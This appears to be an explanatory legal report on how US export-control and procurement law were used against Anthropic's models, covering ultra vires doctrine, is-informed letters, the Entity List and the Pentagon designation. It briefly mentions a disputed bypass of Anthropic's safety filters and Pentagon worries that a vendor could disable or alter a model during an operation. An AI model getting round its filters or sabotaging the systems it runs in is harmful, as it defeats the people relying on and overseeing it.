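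The third way is older than the APA and doesn't depend on it. People who had no statute to sue under could ask a court for an injunction by arguing that an official had no legal authority to act. In 1902 a mail-order healing business won such a case against postal officials who had been withholding its mail. The best-known example is *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Truman claimed no statutory authority and relied on the powers of his office. In a concurring opinion that later courts have followed, Justice Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when Congress has refused.

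*Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a dispute over the closing of the Philadelphia naval shipyard, distinguished a President who claims no statutory authority, like Truman when he seized the steel mills, from one who cites a statute and exceeds it. The first raises a constitutional question, while the second has usually only violated the statute, and courts can't review that violation if the statute leaves the decision to the President's discretion. A presidential order is therefore much less open to challenge in court if it cites a doubtful statute than if it cites none.

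The modern non-statutory claim against agencies comes from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Congress had forbidden the federal labour board to put professional staff in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board did so without a vote, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a suit even though the ordinary review provisions did not. *NRC v. Texas* (2025) confirmed that few other cases will qualify. Texas and a landowner challenged a federal licence to store spent nuclear fuel, arguing that the agency's licensing power did not extend to private sites away from reactors. The Court called this an ordinary argument about statutory authority presented as an ultra vires claim. A challenger must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and against a "specific prohibition" in a statute, and must have no other adequate route to judicial review.

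The Supreme Court likened an ultra vires claim, which argues that the government acted beyond its legal power, to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. In *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025), two legal experts say the ruling may also limit challenges to presidential actions. Anthropic's ultra vires claim failed in the suit over the Pentagon's ban on contractors dealing with the company, even though the government conceded that no statute supported the ban.

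### What is left for export controls

Sections 558(b) and 706(2)(C) of the APA do not apply to Commerce's export controls, and neither does the arbitrary and capricious test. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA. One exception is civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after notice and a hearing on the record. A company that defied an is-informed letter and faced a fine would therefore get more procedure than one that obeyed and objected. Few companies would defy a letter that also threatens criminal prosecution, as Lutnick's did.

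FedEx sued despite the exemption. It had twice settled charges over shipments to restricted parties, the second time for $500,000, and it wanted to stop Commerce from holding couriers liable for shipments they did not know were illegal. FedEx argued that Congress had barred only APA review, so a court could still review in the normal way whether Commerce had exceeded its statute. The D.C. Circuit (2022) instead required a challenger to show that the agency had "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand". FedEx failed this test because the Act did not say that couriers are liable only if they know a shipment is illegal.

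Eleven days later the same court applied this standard to the Entity List, Commerce's public list of parties to whom exports need a licence. Commerce had added Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, for using the forced labour of Muslim minorities. The company denied this, and its lawyers followed the three steps. The Act tells the Secretary of Commerce to list foreign threats under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and critical infrastructure, but human rights appear in a different paragraph, on foreign policy generally. The lawyers concluded that Commerce could not list a company for human rights abuses.

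In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas, writing for a unanimous panel, rejected a company's argument that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow the Commerce Secretary to put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The Act lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out, unless a law prohibits the action. Protecting human rights was one of the Act's stated aims, and no provision forbade using the list for that purpose. The company relied on the usual rules for interpreting statutes, such as the rule that listing some things implies excluding others. Katsas replied that such rules can settle close cases but cannot establish the clear and mandatory prohibition that an ultra vires claim requires. He also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security.

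Katsas's answer to the company's second argument is worse for AI developers. Commerce's own regulation requires "specific and articulable facts" before it lists anyone, and the company argued that the notice contained none. Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can ever be ultra vires, since the doctrine enforces limits set by Congress. Even if it could be, he wrote, a court would not examine the agency's findings or explanation, because that would restore the review Congress had removed.

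Both decisions predate *Loper Bright*, and both describe the non-statutory standard as stricter than *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the APA, from which the Export Control Reform Act is exempt, and the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the strict standard a year after overruling *Chevron*. Although one could argue that courts should now read the Act for themselves too, the gap has probably widened between APA cases, where a judge owes no deference to the agency's reading of its statute, and export cases, where a judge still owes a great deal.

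A company restricted by an export order still has two other arguments. Courts can hear constitutional claims, such as due process, despite a bar on review unless Congress clearly meant to remove them, as Lawfare notes in connection with Anthropic's other dispute. The D.C. Circuit also recognised in the FedEx case that an earlier decision had applied the *Chenery* rule, which bars after-the-fact justifications, to ultra vires suits. The second argument helps most when an agency has cited a provision that does not fit.

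### Comparing the June order with the law it cites

The first provision in Lutnick's letter is section 744.22 of the export regulations. It comes from *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued in January 2021. The text BIS publishes covers military-intelligence users in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few countries under heavier US restrictions. Paragraph (b) lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific" exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to such a user.

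Lutnick's ban covered every foreign national in the world, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice of provision odd for that reason. The provision fits a little better than it first appears to, because the rule guards against diversion and a Chinese agency could obtain access through a user in Canada. The word "specific" is harder to reconcile with the ban, because a worldwide ban on access by all foreigners, including the company's own foreign staff, picks out no particular transaction. That would be a serious objection in an APA case, but under *Changji Esquel* it may be no objection at all, since the rule is a regulation, not a statute.

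The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is a statute, which gives a challenger a better chance. The text on FindLaw allows Commerce to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", but only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, sets up a process that the President runs with several departments and that includes a period for public comment. Whether the provision supports controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore depends on whether anybody had put them, or a category that covers them, through that process before 12 June. Members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick nearly the same question.

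S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence decisions, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He may be right about a letter under section 744.22, but section 4817 allows interim controls only on technology that an interagency process has already identified. Unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification, the citation of section 4817 looks wrong.

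Even then, Commerce could defend itself in court. The Act elsewhere directs the Secretary to set up ways to tell individual companies that they need a licence, and it contains the same catch-all power that supported the Changji listing. A judge would ask which provision forbids an interim control on a technology that nobody has identified. Section 4817 lists what Commerce may control but does not forbid other controls, and the D.C. Circuit has already declined to read that kind of silence as a prohibition.

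### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports, and letting a user type a prompt and read the reply may not count as one. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export law to simply using a model. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick's order covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the last a deemed export, because the regulations treat it as an export to the person's home country.

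The case is clearest for the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so giving them to a foreign engineer probably releases technology. That would justify controls on a small number of Anthropic's employees. Ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers.

For everyone else, the government has to show that access is a release. The Harvard Law Review essay gives three reasons to doubt that it is. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also classified cloud computing, in which customers run their work on someone else's machines, as a service outside its regulations, and a hosted model works in much the same way. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions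 a programmer writes, but not object code, the version a machine runs. Commerce does not count handing over object code as a release, even though an engineer can sometimes, with great effort, work back from it to something like the source.

That last comparison concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities this way without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The argument has some force against a laboratory running thousands of accounts but less against a lawyer in Lyon asking for help with a contract, and the order treated the two alike.

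Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model gives a foreign user working instructions for such a tool, the reply may be the technology, and the user has received it. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions abroad might well need a licence, and it is hard to see why it should matter that a model wrote them. This theory avoids the difficulty about release because the government doesn't have to claim that the user obtained the model.

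But it supports a control on only some replies, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves. The Harvard essay objects that he named no controlled item that the replies would help to build, and that replies nobody has yet requested are again only potential access. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would also depend on Anthropic's filters being unable to reliably block the dangerous replies. The legal question therefore depends on the factual dispute about the Amazon bypass, on which Commerce published no findings. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, so an agency that fears a leak normally stops the export first and judges the technical merits later. This fairly describes how officials think about exports, but it assumes that access to a model is an export.

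In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law does not cover hosted software. The inference is natural, but the D.C. Circuit would not give it much weight. When Changji Esquel pointed to a pending bill that would have added human rights to the listing criteria, Judge Katsas answered that Congress might simply want to settle a disputed point, and that what Congress does later is no guide to what an earlier statute means.

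Commerce had at least one power that avoids the debate about exports. The January 2021 rule also restricts what US persons may do in connection with foreign military intelligence, and BIS made clear that it applies even when no controlled item is involved. On its face, the rule could cover an American company that knowingly served a Chinese military-intelligence agency through a chat window. It would not cover the Canadian engineer or the lawyer in Lyon. Sanctions law is broader, and the Treasury already uses it to block some cloud services to Russia, but the emergency statute behind it protects "informational materials", which may include a model's replies.

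On an ordinary reading, the order probably went beyond the provisions it cited, certainly in its breadth and perhaps in treating access as an export at all. But a judge in Washington would probably have let it stand under the standard that applies to export controls.

### The Legion Legaltech suit

Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, challenged the government's authority in a lawsuit filed in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act. It also argued that the model's replies were informational materials. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that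 it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports. Only the injunction fits easily with a non-statutory claim, because vacating an order is a remedy under the APA.

There is no reported ruling in the case. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which probably left nothing for an injunction to stop. In a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the withdrawal on the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, so he conceded nothing about his power to impose the order. A court can sometimes continue a case after the government stops the challenged conduct, if the government might do it again. To show that it might, Legion could quote Kessler, who told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they do not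 follow the voluntary testing process.

Short orders will often end without a court ruling. An eighteen-day restriction can achieve its purpose before a judge reads the first brief, and the company that received it has a strong incentive to negotiate. The legal question about access then stays open for the next developer, which has to decide within hours whether to obey.

### When nobody names the law

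The check depends on its first step, which outsiders could not take until the press obtained Lutnick's letter. Just Security made a good guess at the statute but described Commerce's power to send private letters as one concerning weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick had relied on the military-intelligence rule, which has different limits. A lawyer working from Just Security's analysis would have prepared to argue about whether a chatbot can contribute to a nuclear or biological weapon, and would have missed the list of countries and the word "specific" in the military-intelligence rule.

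A non-statutory claim is especially hard to bring when the government doesn't name the power it is using, because the challenger must identify a specific statutory prohibition that the agency violated and can't do so without knowing the statute. Government lawyers, meanwhile, can search all of federal law for a statute that supports the action. In 1971, for example, President Nixon imposed an import surcharge under two tariff statutes. When importers sued, his lawyers defended it under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime statute he had not invoked, and an appeals court accepted the new basis. The U.S. Supreme Court's tariff opinion describes this after-the-fact use as the only time a President had relied on that statute for tariffs.

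The *Chenery* rule should prevent this, but it works best when the agency has committed itself to something in writing. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, so the company's lawyers knew from the first evening which ones to read. But six days later the members of Congress were asking him to identify "every other" authority on which the department relied, since an agency may rely on authorities its letter does not cite. Anyone who receives such an order should put the same question to the agency in writing at once, and keep the reply or a record that none came. The public has a weaker tool, the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption in section 4821 does not cover that act (section 552 of the APA), so anyone can still request an export order and the legal memorandum behind it. However, Commerce can withhold classified material and much licensing information, and a reply may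 take longer than the order lasts.

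## Export-control letters and the Entity List

Commerce normally uses export controls to stop sales to a particular foreign buyer. It can do that by writing privately to the seller, as Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, or by publicly naming the buyer on the Entity List. A letter binds only the company that receives it, while a listing binds anyone, in any country, who handles goods, software or technology covered by US export rules.

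The listing procedure has more safeguards, but it does not apply to American AI developers. Section 744.11 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, which sets the general grounds for listing, forbids BIS to list any US person. Commerce therefore could not have put Anthropic on the list, and an American developer that worries Commerce can expect a letter instead.

| | Is-informed letter | Entity List |
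|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The seller | The foreign buyer, through a public notice |
| Who decides | A BIS official, sometimes on a committee's instructions | A committee of several departments, by majority vote |
| Grounds | Usually an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use | "Specific and articulable facts" pointing to a threat |
| Warning beforehand | None required | None required |
| Publication | None required | Federal Register, with a short reason |
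| How it ends | BIS withdraws it | The committee votes unanimously for removal |

### How a letter works

Most export controls on a particular use depend on what the seller knows. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 744.23*, for example, a company needs a licence to send certain chips to China if it knows they will go into a supercomputer there. Once BIS has told a company by letter that a specified export carries an unacceptable risk of ending up in a forbidden use, the company needs a licence whatever it believes about the customer. A seller that already knows about the forbidden use needs a licence even if it has never received a letter.

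Under the regulations, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this notice for chips and supercomputers. Section 744.11 names two officials with different titles. The officials can give notice by telephone, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. *§ 744.6* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, had the same two-day rule in August 2026. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Lutnick signed the June order himself. An objection that the wrong official signed would probably fail, because the officials named in the regulations work for him and breach of a regulation is a weak ground for a challenge in export cases.

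A letter under section 744.11 must state the licence requirement, any limits on licence exceptions and the policy BIS will apply to applications, but it need not state any facts. None of these provisions sets an expiry date for a letter or requires BIS to publish it or review it later. In July, according to S&P Global, Kessler told a House committee that the June order was based not on a phone call but on an "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The regulations did not require Lutnick to attach that evaluation to the order.

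Kessler's view that these letters need no sign-off from other departments is right for some letters and doubtful for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must apply section 744.11, including its paragraph on letters, in line with the decisions of the End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that runs the Entity List. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* allows the committee to inform a company individually instead of listing a party, in which case its chair prepares the letter. The paragraphs on chip letters and on notices to US persons do not mention the committee. This gives an official in a hurry a reason to choose a legal basis that leaves the other departments out.

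The company's formal remedy is to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the form takes just under half an hour to fill in. President Clinton's Executive Order 12981 (1995) gives the government 90 days to decide an application or send it to the President, excluding certain periods, such as the time the applicant takes to answer questions.

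A chip maker can estimate its chances of getting a licence because section 744.23 lists the factors: the level of the technology, the customers, the seller's compliance plans and existing contracts. BIS presumes refusal for most buyers headquartered in China and approval for those based in the United States or certain allied countries. Anthropic had no comparable guide for a language model. Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick to ask for his criteria and timetable for granting a licence. In practice, a licence was of little use to a company with so many foreign users, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

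### The chip letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Nvidia a letter on 26 August 2022 requiring a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. The public found out within days, because Nvidia had to warn investors that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were in doubt. Six weeks later BIS announced a public rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment.

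BIS followed the same sequence with the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Commerce had ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, after a chip it had made turned up in a Huawei product. In January 2025 BIS published a rule requiring chip foundries to presume that such chips need a licence unless the customer meets certain conditions. Just Security notes that these letters often precede broader public restrictions.

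Other letters had no corresponding public rule. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits, and Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. By July Nvidia had announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In May 2025 BIS sent letters to the leading makers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, and withdrew them in early July during trade talks with China.

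The 2022 letter is easier to defend than the software letters. It stopped shipments while officials finished a rule that would bind everyone, so the secrecy was short and had an obvious purpose. The software letters were the whole policy, and BIS could issue them and then drop them as part of a bargain without explaining either decision. Outsiders learned of these letters largely because the companies had to inform shareholders. A privately held AI developer has no such duty, so it could receive a letter that nobody else ever hears about.

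BIS can also issue a public is-informed notice to everyone at once by printing it in the regulations. In section 744.6, the bureau "is hereby informing" Americans that they need a licence to support advanced chip production in China.

### How a company gets onto the list

The Commerce Department chairs the End-User Review Committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member agency can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal unless the members unanimously postpone. Adding a company takes a majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to two higher interagency boards and then to the President. These rules are in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, last amended in 2024, and CustomsMobile's copy matched that version when checked in August 2026.

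The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is far below proof. The Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in 1968 to describe what a police officer needs to stop and frisk someone. A company can meet the standard because of circumstances outside its control, for example if its government keeps preventing US officials from inspecting how it uses US goods.

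The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) expanded the original grounds in the same rule that gave listed companies an explicit right to ask for removal. The committee never has to tell a company that it is under consideration or hear from it. The company also cannot expect a court to test the facts afterwards, because of the exemption from APA review.

### What Megaspeed's entry contains

In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's AI chips, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. According to the rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS based the listing on a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing commodities to unauthorised uses or users. BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Each company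 now needs a licence for every item subject to US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

Megaspeed can learn from the entry which department acted, what kind of conduct worried it and what the restriction covers, but not the shipment, customer or date it would need to rebut the finding. All seven companies received the same one-sentence explanation, although they may have played quite different parts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. An Alibaba subsidiary would presumably want to know whether the committee had evidence about its own conduct or only about Megaspeed's.

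Officials had been more forthcoming a week earlier. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) updated the public on the investigation, which had just attracted heavy press attention. According to ChinaTechNews, the departments disclosed that they had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia had put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. American and Singaporean officials had also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

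Megaspeed had some chance to answer before the listing, but only in an interview as the subject of an investigation. The regulations gave it no right to that interview, and an interviewee can hardly respond to a proposed finding without knowing what it is. But the listing followed about two years of inquiry, so it is a poor example of a government acting on a hunch. If the committee had evidence from the inspection, it could probably have published another sentence or two of explanation without endangering anyone.

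### Getting off the list

A listed company can write to the committee's chair to request removal, giving reasons and evidence. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, which seems low for a company trying to disprove allegations it has not seen. The chair sends the request to the member agencies, which vote under the same 30-day rule. Unlike listing, removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list unless another agency escalates the matter, which the company itself cannot do.

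The 30 days start when the chair circulates the request, and the regulation sets no deadline for circulating it. The members can also agree to postpone. The written reply must state the decision and that it is final, but need not explain it. People who object to other Bureau of Industry and Security decisions can appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days, according to a copy of the appeal rules on ChanRobles, a legal database, but Supplement No. 5 bars listed companies from using this process. A company that received a letter may be able to use it, though in Anthropic's case the appeal would have gone to Kessler, whose superior had signed the order.

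Critics of the Entity List are right that listings get no neutral review, since the departments that voted to add a company also decide whether to remove it. Their complaint that the government has no duty to keep the list up to date is only partly right. Supplement No. 5 requires regular reviews of whether the grounds for each listing still apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's public guidance says the committee does this every year. But the committee does not have to tell the company the result, and even if it finds that the grounds no longer apply, it can remove the company only by a unanimous vote.

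Additions to the Entity List far outnumber removals. In 2025 BIS added 82 entities in March, 32 in September and 29 in October, and removed one in November, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). BIS made no changes in the first half of 2026. Kharon, a risk-data company, counted more than 3,400 entities on the list in September 2025.

BIS does not regularly publish how long it takes to remove a company from the Entity List, and the known cases vary widely. The quickest recent case seems to be Arrow Electronics, an American distributor whose Chinese business Commerce listed in October 2025. Caixin (2025), a Chinese business news outlet, reports that Arrow got permission to resume normal trade ten days after it took action. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes how BIS announced the November removal together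 with a larger concession to China. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, waited about eight months in 2024 and had to promise to leave dozens of countries. Both companies had something concrete to offer, but a company that denies the allegation altogether has a harder task because it cannot offer to stop conduct it says never happened.

### The gap in 2026 and the affiliates rule

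From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, compared the list to whack-a-mole in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2026) and warned that the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. BIS replied that it works daily to combat "bad actors", according to the Miami Herald.

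The Entity List probably went eight months without additions because of the trade truce with China, not because there were no suspicious buyers. The truce also seems to have stalled the most ambitious recent change to the list. Listed companies can often keep buying through subsidiaries with different names, so in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

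In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives the legal authority and the new date but no reason, and states that BIS had not considered the public comments on the original rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. As of early December, the rule is due to return in five weeks unless BIS extends the suspension again.

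The rule would close a loophole, but it would also restrict half-owned subsidiaries without the committee ever considering whether they had done anything wrong. BIS would have let a subsidiary ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's entry, but the subsidiary would have had to make the case and win a unanimous vote. BIS suspended that procedure along with the rule.

### When silence is worth its cost

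There is a good argument for not warning a foreign buyer. A company that hears about a proposed listing can stockpile chips or set up a new firm to buy them. A private letter to the company's supplier can block a sale while investigators are still watching the buyer. A public explanation could also identify an informant inside the company.

Neither point helps much when the letter's recipient is itself the target of the restriction. Anthropic was the seller, and its ordinary foreign users could not stockpile models that run on Anthropic's servers. The closest equivalent would be a foreign laboratory rushing to train on the models' answers before the cutoff. Officials could have prevented that by asking Anthropic to keep the discussion confidential for a few days. BIS can also include a full statement of facts in a private letter.

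Members of Congress have objected more to the practice of making policy through private letters to companies than to any single letter. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policy is increasingly made this way. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not automatically mean more national security. He has a point, since a rule that takes a year to write offers no protection during that year.

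But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write public rules that take effect at once. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication in November, with its reasons attached and 60 days for comments afterwards. It restricts the sale of advanced chips to overseas data centres that would supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already doing so got 90 days to obtain a licence. Because the rule controls the chips themselves, BIS did not have to argue that logging in to a computer remotely is an export.

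Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a comparable route for AI models by publishing a control in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items it wants to control before settling their permanent classification. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. That control took effect immediately and applied to every maker of such software. The difficulty is that BIS would have to state a technical threshold, which other developers' models might also cross.

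## Deciding whether the company must be heard first

The Commerce Department can restrict a company by letter, or add a foreign buyer to its list, without warning anyone first. The Pentagon has less freedom when it excludes a supplier. One of its statutes requires it to give the company notice and 30 days to answer. Even where no statute does so, the Constitution can require a prior hearing, which is a chance to answer, in writing or in person, before the restriction takes effect. An official in a hurry would rather hold the hearing afterward. Between 14 August and 25 September 2026, federal courts ruled on four Pentagon blacklistings in which the company got no prior hearing. The companies won on that point in two cases and lost in two.

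### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on the same day. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of title 10, in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks, according to Lawfare. It lets the Secretary of War keep a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used to run weapons or command forces. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any federal agency can use it, and it covers information technology much more broadly.

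| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Risk assessment | From the Under Secretary for Intelligence | Officials review any assessment the government has available |
| Joint recommendation | From senior acquisition and technology officials | From the same kind of officials |
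| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company first | None required | Required, with 30 days to respond |
| In an emergency | No special rule | Notice and response can follow the exclusion |
| Report to Congress | Required, with the less intrusive measures considered | Required, but can wait in an emergency |
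| Where to sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Under section 3252 the company sees nothing while officials prepare the assessment, the recommendation and the finding. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's California case, supposed that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, who generally have no due process rights. The internal steps are therefore the only check before the designation takes effect, which makes skipping one more serious.

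Under section 4713, the agency must tell the company that it is considering a recommendation, explain the basis as far as national security allows, and consider any reply sent within 30 days. If the agency head finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the company first, but it must still send the notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable.

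The two statutes also send challengers to different courts. According to Lawfare, a company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit directly. Under section 3252, if the Secretary limits disclosure of his determination, no federal court may review what he did "under such authority". Another analysis in Lawfare argues that those words may protect only the decision to limit disclosure, leaving the designation itself open to review. On the broader reading, the Secretary could put a designation beyond ordinary review by keeping it secret, which would give him a strong incentive for secrecy. The rule did not stop Anthropic's suit, and the government eventually filed its whole record on the public docket.

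### From a contract dispute to two designations

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin's final ruling, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two.

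Each side had a serious reason. Amodei said that Claude could not yet reliably make lethal decisions on its own, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. Secretary Hegseth believed a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 he told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept, and threatened a designation if it didn't.

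Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, that no military contractor could do business with it, and that "This decision is final."

At that point nobody had written a risk assessment. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote a four-page assessment the following Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

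Michael argued that an AI model is a black box, open to manipulation, and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic considers that incident a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. In court, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main problem was trust. She spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

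Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until 19 March.

### The California judgment

Lin blocked all the measures on 26 March. In that ruling, posted on LessWrong as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that the government had never applied this label to a domestic company. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim.

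Lin held that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest under the stigma-plus test, as Hesai had nine days earlier. The government argued that there was no stigma because Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. Anthropic estimated that without her order it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients.

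The government then needed an urgent reason for acting without a prior hearing, and Lin found none. Her example of real urgency was a freeze on a suspected terrorist group's money, which the group could move if warned. Here the Pentagon tested each Claude model before installing it and decided when to install the next one, so nothing could change in its systems while Anthropic wrote a reply. The government answered that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration within 30 days or go to court. Lin thought a later hearing was enough only if the government had a strong justification for skipping the earlier one. She also noted that the government had been under her March order for five months without identifying any harm.

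That last point is weaker than it looks. The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout those months, and Lin's order never required the Pentagon to use Claude. The military could keep Anthropic out regardless of the California case, so the absence of harm there is little evidence of how urgent the exclusion was.

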